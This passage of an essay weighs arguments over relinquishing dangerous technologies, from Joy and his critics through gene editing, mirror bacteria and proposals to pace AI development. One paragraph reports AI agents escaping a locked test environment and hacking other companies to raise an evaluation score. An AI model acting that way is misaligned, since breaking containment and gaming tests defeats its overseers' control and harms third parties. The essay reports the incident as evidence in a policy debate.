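The Soviet program was real, and Joy should have mentioned it, but its cause is less clear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, recalled in his memoir that he and his colleagues had disbelieved President Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were still working in secret. If that was the general view in Moscow, the Soviets were afraid of falling behind, and inspections might have reassured them, but the convention provided for no routine inspections. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence against unverified bans than against the verified one Joy wanted. This doesn't help Joy much, though, because he had offered the "verification regime" for biological weapons as his model.

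Postrel read the American decision differently. She noted that the United States gave up biological weapons but kept the Centers for Disease Control and went on inoculating its troops. She wanted "a portfolio of resilient responses" of this kind. The precedent fits her proposal better than Joy's, because the country renounced a use of biology but kept the knowledge, whereas Joy would limit the pursuit of knowledge itself.

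Reynolds and Kopel end by noting that, despite all this work, nobody used the weapons they describe. Regis attributes this to political and cultural restraints. This complicates their argument, because a ban is one way to build such restraints, even if some governments cheat.

### The cures that would never come

Max More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. More agreed that relinquishment would be the rational choice if it greatly reduced the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice. He thought neither condition held, because relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding worldwide and people would go on dying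 of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He described aging and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time.

Joy faced this objection at a forum in San Francisco in February 2001. Asked about a child with incurable cancer, he said he could imagine "letting someone suffer to protect the group". By his own account, people had walked out when he said it before. Ken Culver, who worked on gene-based medicine at the drug company Novartis, replied that the issue was everyone's health, not only the individual's. This answers Joy's wording well, because the group includes people who get cancer.

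The argument that a ban would delay cures doesn't settle the matter, though. With six billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average, before counting future generations. Roughly 50 million people died of all causes in 2000. On this crude comparison, a ban that lowered the risk by one point would be worth it even if it delayed the cure for every cause of death by a year, but a delay of decades could easily reverse the result. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a ban would work at all and how soon the cures would arrive without one.

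More also argued that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. Few readers will accept this argument, because people have to survive to make discoveries.

Kurzweil also stressed the cures that would be lost, and warned that abandoning whole fields would give terrorists a monopoly on deadly expertise. But he accepted relinquishment "at the right level". He supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. He also favored Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines must get their copying instructions from a secure central server and stop multiplying without it. He noted that this was impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own instructions. He also wanted regulators and some computer-assisted surveillance,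 which many libertarians would dislike.

To show that nobody can abandon nanotechnology as a whole, Kurzweil quotes Kaczynski's claim that people cannot discard the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. This is oddly in tension with Kurzweil's own narrow limits, which assume that people can, at least sometimes, separate the two.

Several of Joy's other opponents accepted narrow limits too. Reynolds thought a moratorium on some specific work might someday be appropriate, and More allowed for voluntary limits where a safer route existed. Freitas went further and in 2000 proposed an immediate international moratorium on building self-replicating machines that could forage for themselves, though he exempted software simulations. Drexler and a colleague wrote in 2004 that such machines "can and should be prohibited". Joy and these opponents therefore disagreed mainly about how much to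 forbid.

### Bailey on liberty

In San Francisco, Joy proposed limits on free speech to stop the spread of dangerous technical knowledge, which made the libertarian objection easier to make. Scheinin reports that Joy answered critics who had called him an enemy of the open society by asking, "What are we getting from society if we can't protect it from these kooks?"

Bailey's *Nanotech Negativism*, published that July, had a different target, Pat Mooney's 128-page report for the Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI). RAFI's *The "ETC" Century* (2001) announced the report as a warning about new technologies and concentrated corporate power. According to the Foresight Institute, which found Bailey's response "rather vituperative", he worried that scenarios like gray goo would inspire "authoritarian repression to monitor or prevent the research". He also mocked the idea of an international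 body to regulate technology, joking that even rampaging nanobots could not outgrow a United Nations bureaucracy.

In another essay, which the Foresight Institute quoted, he wrote that people should instead "proceed by trial and error" with nanotechnology and fix problems as they arose. He expected something to go wrong eventually, as it had with electricity, cars and computers. If an international convention had evaluated new technologies in the nineteenth century, he argued, we would probably still be riding horses and drinking whiskey for anesthesia.

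This is good advice about most products, including most nanotechnology. Bailey could extend it to gray goo by borrowing the argument that nobody will make gray goo by accident, but the advice doesn't address a plague that someone releases deliberately.

In "Enough Already," his 2003 *Reason* review of Bill McKibben's *Enough*, Bailey disputed McKibben's call for humanity to stop before it engineered its own children. McKibben had offered three precedents: Ming China destroyed its great ocean-going fleet, Tokugawa Japan gave up guns, and the Amish decide together which technologies to accept. Bailey answered that China's emperors, not its people, chose to abandon the ships, and did so to keep control. He argued that Japan's warrior class likewise had strong reasons to keep guns away from peasants.

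Bailey's charge of despotism is fair, but it implies that these rulers did suppress a technology for generations. Relinquishment would then sometimes be possible, which Postrel and More had denied. Bailey might have done better to question the cases. The historian David Howell has since shown that Japanese villagers kept large numbers of guns, often to protect their crops from animals, so the country never really gave them up. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers could not keep them out, which is the kind of vulnerability Reynolds feared.

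Bailey's argument about the Amish is better. They live in an open society, and anyone may leave or join them. He concludes that one group can refuse a technology without refusing it for everybody else. McKibben wanted the decision made through democratic politics: "We will have to choose." Bailey replies that each person must be free to choose, because matters of birth, disease and death are "personal questions" rather than democratic ones.

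This is persuasive for a treatment that makes someone live longer. It is less persuasive for engineered children, who have no say, which is why McKibben called these technologies "anti-choice." Bailey answers that nobody has ever consented to their genes, and that few children would resent their parents for removing a gene for early Alzheimer's disease. But an Amish farmer cannot opt out of an engineered epidemic, so in that case even a libertarian has grounds for a common rule like the one Bailey accepted for CFCs.

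### Other brakes

John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research center PARC, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought that optimists and pessimists were making the same mistake, which they called technological determinism (Brown and Duguid 2001, *Don't Count Society Out*). Both look at a technology by itself, extend its path into the future, and then cheer or despair. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household nuclear power and nuclear cars this way, leaving out money, politics, protest and a great deal of engineering.

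Their best example is genetically modified food. In the late 1990s its supporters and opponents both thought it was unstoppable. Then European regulators, Indian farmers and shoppers resisted, and companies retreated. StarLink, a modified corn, earned its maker less than $1 million from licensing, while dealing with contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions. The retreat counts against Joy's claim that humanity was moving into the new century with "no brakes", and against More and Kurzweil when they treat progress as inevitable. It's especially awkward for Bailey, because the resistance included activists he was attacking.

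Brown and Duguid share Bailey's concern about liberty. They cite Thomas Malthus, whose projections implied that population would grow 256-fold by 2000. It grew about sixfold, but his forecast helped justify harsh treatment of the poor. They warn that people who overestimate today's dangers may come to see civil liberties as an "expendable luxury".

Brown and Duguid were also confident that robots posed little threat, partly because machines could not hold a proper conversation, but that part of their case is out of date. On genetics and nanotechnology, they argue that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change, and that scientists in connected laboratories monitor one another. But neither consumers nor colleagues can restrain someone who works alone and has nothing to sell. Brown and Duguid concede in a note that people who cut themselves off, as Kaczynski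 did, can be a significant threat, though "hardly to society as a whole", a claim Joy disputed.

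## How have the two sides' claims fared since 2001?

In the quarter century since Bailey's essay, nobody has released a self-copying organism or machine that threatened society as a whole. That is evidence against the gloomiest forecasts but little evidence against moderate ones. If the chance of such a catastrophe had been 9.5 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years would have been only about 8 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been about 78 percent. The risk may also have been near zero at first and be rising now, since Joy feared technologies that did not exist yet.

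It is easier to judge whether limits work, because governments and scientists have tried several.

### Modified crops

Bailey feared the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty agreed on in January 2000 that lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms without scientific certainty that they would do harm. The protocol took effect in 2003, and more than 170 countries have joined, though not the United States. Planting of genetically modified crops still expanded, from about 53 million hectares in 2001 to about 190 million in 2019. Brazil became the second-largest grower even though it had joined the protocol.

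Europe kept genetically modified crops out of its fields, apart from one insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soy. Europe gave up fairly little by refusing the crops, because shoppers distrusted the food and farmers could do without the seeds.

The harm to poorer countries may have been much greater. Joy had thought golden rice was probably a good thing. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay. Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready early in the 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version contained little of the vitamin A precursor, and breeders later had trouble with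 yields. Still, Bailey was right that excessive caution can kill people, even if this treaty was much weaker than he feared.

### Edited children

Rich Hayes, who had called for a global ban on inheritable genetic changes at the Teach-In, got most of what he wanted. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo and none that explicitly allowed it.

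In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He worked with a small team and standard tools. The news broke after a journalist found his trial in a public registry. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later added a specific ban to its criminal law. Postrel's doubts about policing look justified here, since no inspector caught him. But punishment may have deterred others, since no other scientist announced an edited child in the seven years after his announcement.

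Few people have had much reason to try embryo editing, because parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead. That may be changing. By 2025, several American start-ups were working toward embryo editing, and three scientific and industry groups had called for a ten-year moratorium.

The harm from a breach of this ban on edited babies is also limited to the children and their descendants. The ban has had one known violator in all that time, which is a good record, but a single violator of a ban on engineered plagues could cause a disaster.

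### Mirror bacteria

Scientists came closest to Joy's idea of relinquishment in December 2024, when 38 of them wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Most of life's molecules are either left-handed or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

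Some of the 38 had been working toward mirror cells themselves. They asked funders not to support the work unless new evidence showed it was safe, but wanted research on mirror-image molecules for drugs to continue. This is nearly what Joy meant by relinquishment, because it covers research as well as products, the danger comes from self-replication, and scientists acted before anyone had the technology. Unlike Joy, they specified what they wanted to give up.

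The scientists who opposed creating mirror bacteria gave up little, though, because they thought one was at least a decade away, no company was selling one, and drug makers can produce small mirror molecules chemically. It is harder to decide where a ban should begin. During 2025 researchers disagreed about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins. These could help make drugs but would also be a big step toward a living mirror cell. Reynolds had predicted this kind of trouble for a ban on assemblers. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium in 2025, but in January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that the international community still had no plan for dealing with the risk.

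Elsewhere in biology, dangerous knowledge spread much as Joy had expected. In 2018 a Canadian team published an account of how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

Covid-19 gave Bailey's side some evidence for its faith in defenses. Companies had effective vaccines within a year of seeing the virus's genome, and by one estimate, vaccination prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in its first year. But the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. The vaccines were developed remarkably fast but still came too late for millions of people, and this virus killed only a small fraction of those it infected.

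### Nanotechnology

Pat Mooney's organization, by then called the ETC Group, proposed a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials in January 2003, but no government adopted it. Regulators mostly treated nanomaterials like other chemicals. The European Union has required cosmetics makers to label them since 2013. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide, a white coloring that contains some nanoscale particles, from food because its food safety agency could no longer rule out damage to DNA. This resembled trial and error in that the ban came after the coloring was already in use, but the regulator took a precautionary approach and treated unresolved doubt about safety as enough reason to act.

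Nanotechnology has also brought benefits, such as the tiny fat particles that carry genetic instructions into the body in some Covid vaccines. A ban as broad as the one Bailey attributed to Joy might have prevented their development.

Self-replicating assemblers, which Joy expected by about 2020, have not appeared. In 2021 American researchers described clumps of frog cells that push loose cells together into new clumps, which then do the same. But this works only in a dish where someone supplies the cells, and it stops after a few generations. Without assemblers, nobody has found out whether a ban on them would hold or whether people could contain an accident. The guideline Kurzweil supported, against building anything that could replicate in a natural environment, has held so far because no nanotechnologist has been able to build such a thing.

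The phase-out of CFCs, which Bailey had accepted, did hold against strong commercial incentives, though it lies outside Joy's three fields. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years despite the treaty. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. Manufacturers had substitutes to switch to, and anyone can detect gas leaking from a secret factory by sampling the air, whereas a secret biology laboratory gives off no such signal.

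### Bailey on thinking machines

Commercial incentives are stronger in artificial intelligence than in either of the other fields, and artificial intelligence is also where Bailey later came closest to agreeing with Joy. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, his December 2014 review for Reason of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he wrote that Bostrom was "most likely right" that people could not switch off a superintelligent machine or change its goals. If so, they would get only one chance to give it the right goals, and could not correct a mistake by trial and error, the approach Bailey had recommended for nanotechnology.

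Bailey did not conclude that research should stop. Bostrom wanted it to advance slowly, and proposed a principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Bailey called this a "nice sentiment" but thought commercial and international rivalry made it unlikely that everyone would adopt it. His objection is about feasibility and does not show that the danger is any smaller.

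In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies paused. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, which is probably also by Bailey, argues that the letter demanded nearly perfect foresight, and lists earlier prophets of doom who had been wrong. One was Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. But those odds still gave humanity a one-in-four chance, so survival alone doesn't show that they were foolish.

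The article recommends trial and error after all, because GPT-4 was not a superintelligence. This recommendation is consistent with the 2014 review only if people can tell when trial and error stops being safe. The article also endorses the economist Robin Hanson's advice to wait until AI shows new "failure modes" before designing new controls.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this in July and paused its model training because of it. Trial and error worked here, since the company noticed the failure and could respond. But Hanson's reason for waiting is much weaker now that there are incidents like this to examine.

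Bailey wrote more often about jobs. Reason's *Were the Luddites Right?*, from about 2013, recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1948 warning of disastrous unemployment from automated factories. American employment instead rose from 59 million in 1950 to 146 million in 2007, while the population roughly doubled. Bailey also reports that hourly wages fell nearly 30 percent between 1973 and 2011 for men who had not finished high school, but he still expected new industries to provide work, as they had before.

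Bailey returned to the subject in *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?* (Bailey 2017). According to Ricochet's *A Techno-Optimist Take on Automation and Jobs*, he played down a finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each additional industrial robot eliminated 5.6 American jobs. In July 2026 Acemoglu, known as a skeptic about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. Displaced workers may find other work, so this forecast doesn't refute Bailey. *Don't Panic* (Higgins 2026) makes much the same case as Bailey, using the example of farm labor, which shrank enormously without causing lasting mass unemployment. Bailey's claims about jobs have held up better than Rifkin's so far. But farmhands could move to work that machines couldn't do, and Joy was worried about machines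 that could do everything better than people.

### Slowing AI down

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signers ask for an international effort, as MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) shows, but they don't ask anyone to give up a line of research.

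Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made more definite proposals that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. A company with a much more capable new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later ones. The delay is meant to keep AI systems from building successors without human intervention or understanding.

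Joy wanted people to give up certain knowledge, while Amodei wants them to acquire it more slowly and with more supervision. The waiting period temporarily bars one use of each new model. Only Amodei's opposition to fully automated self-improvement resembles relinquishment, and it covers just one way of building AI.

Such a delay may be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates with high uncertainty that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

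Postrel's picture of inspectors in every garage does not fit these proposals well. Training the most powerful models takes huge data centers, so regulators would have to watch only a handful of companies. Joy thought the dangerous technologies would need no large facilities, but frontier AI does, which makes limits easier to enforce than he expected. Smaller models are harder to control because people can download and modify them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) mention in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about this. An evaluator inside the original company can do little about copies already in circulation.

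Reynolds feared that a ban would leave rogue states with a monopoly, and this argument has hardly changed since. Amodei makes a version of it when he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. If Lifland is right about how long the slowdown must last, an American law alone can't do what Amodei hopes. If China won't agree, even Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

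More's argument about lost cures also applies, but it is weaker against a short delay. With 8 billion people alive and about 60 million deaths a year, a two-month delay to every cure would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. The delay might not cut the risk by that much.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain. This objection hardly applied to Joy, who was not running a genetics or nanotechnology company. As VandeHei and Allen report, Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that makers of small custom models cannot. Those costs are a real problem for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. But Amodei addresses his rules to frontier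 companies, so they would affect most small custom models only if Congress wrote the law too broadly.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred to discipline companies through product liability. This is close to Bailey's trial and error, with courts making the corrections. It works when the victims survive to sue and the company can pay damages. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Reason remained skeptical, and Steven Greenhut's column there, *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026), predicted that measures to slow AI would more likely produce lawsuits than anything useful.

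So far the companies have slowed themselves down only briefly. Besides OpenAI's pause, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Both companies showed real restraint, because they had strong commercial reasons to keep going, but Lifland estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In September 2026 the leading laboratories also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and "no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown.
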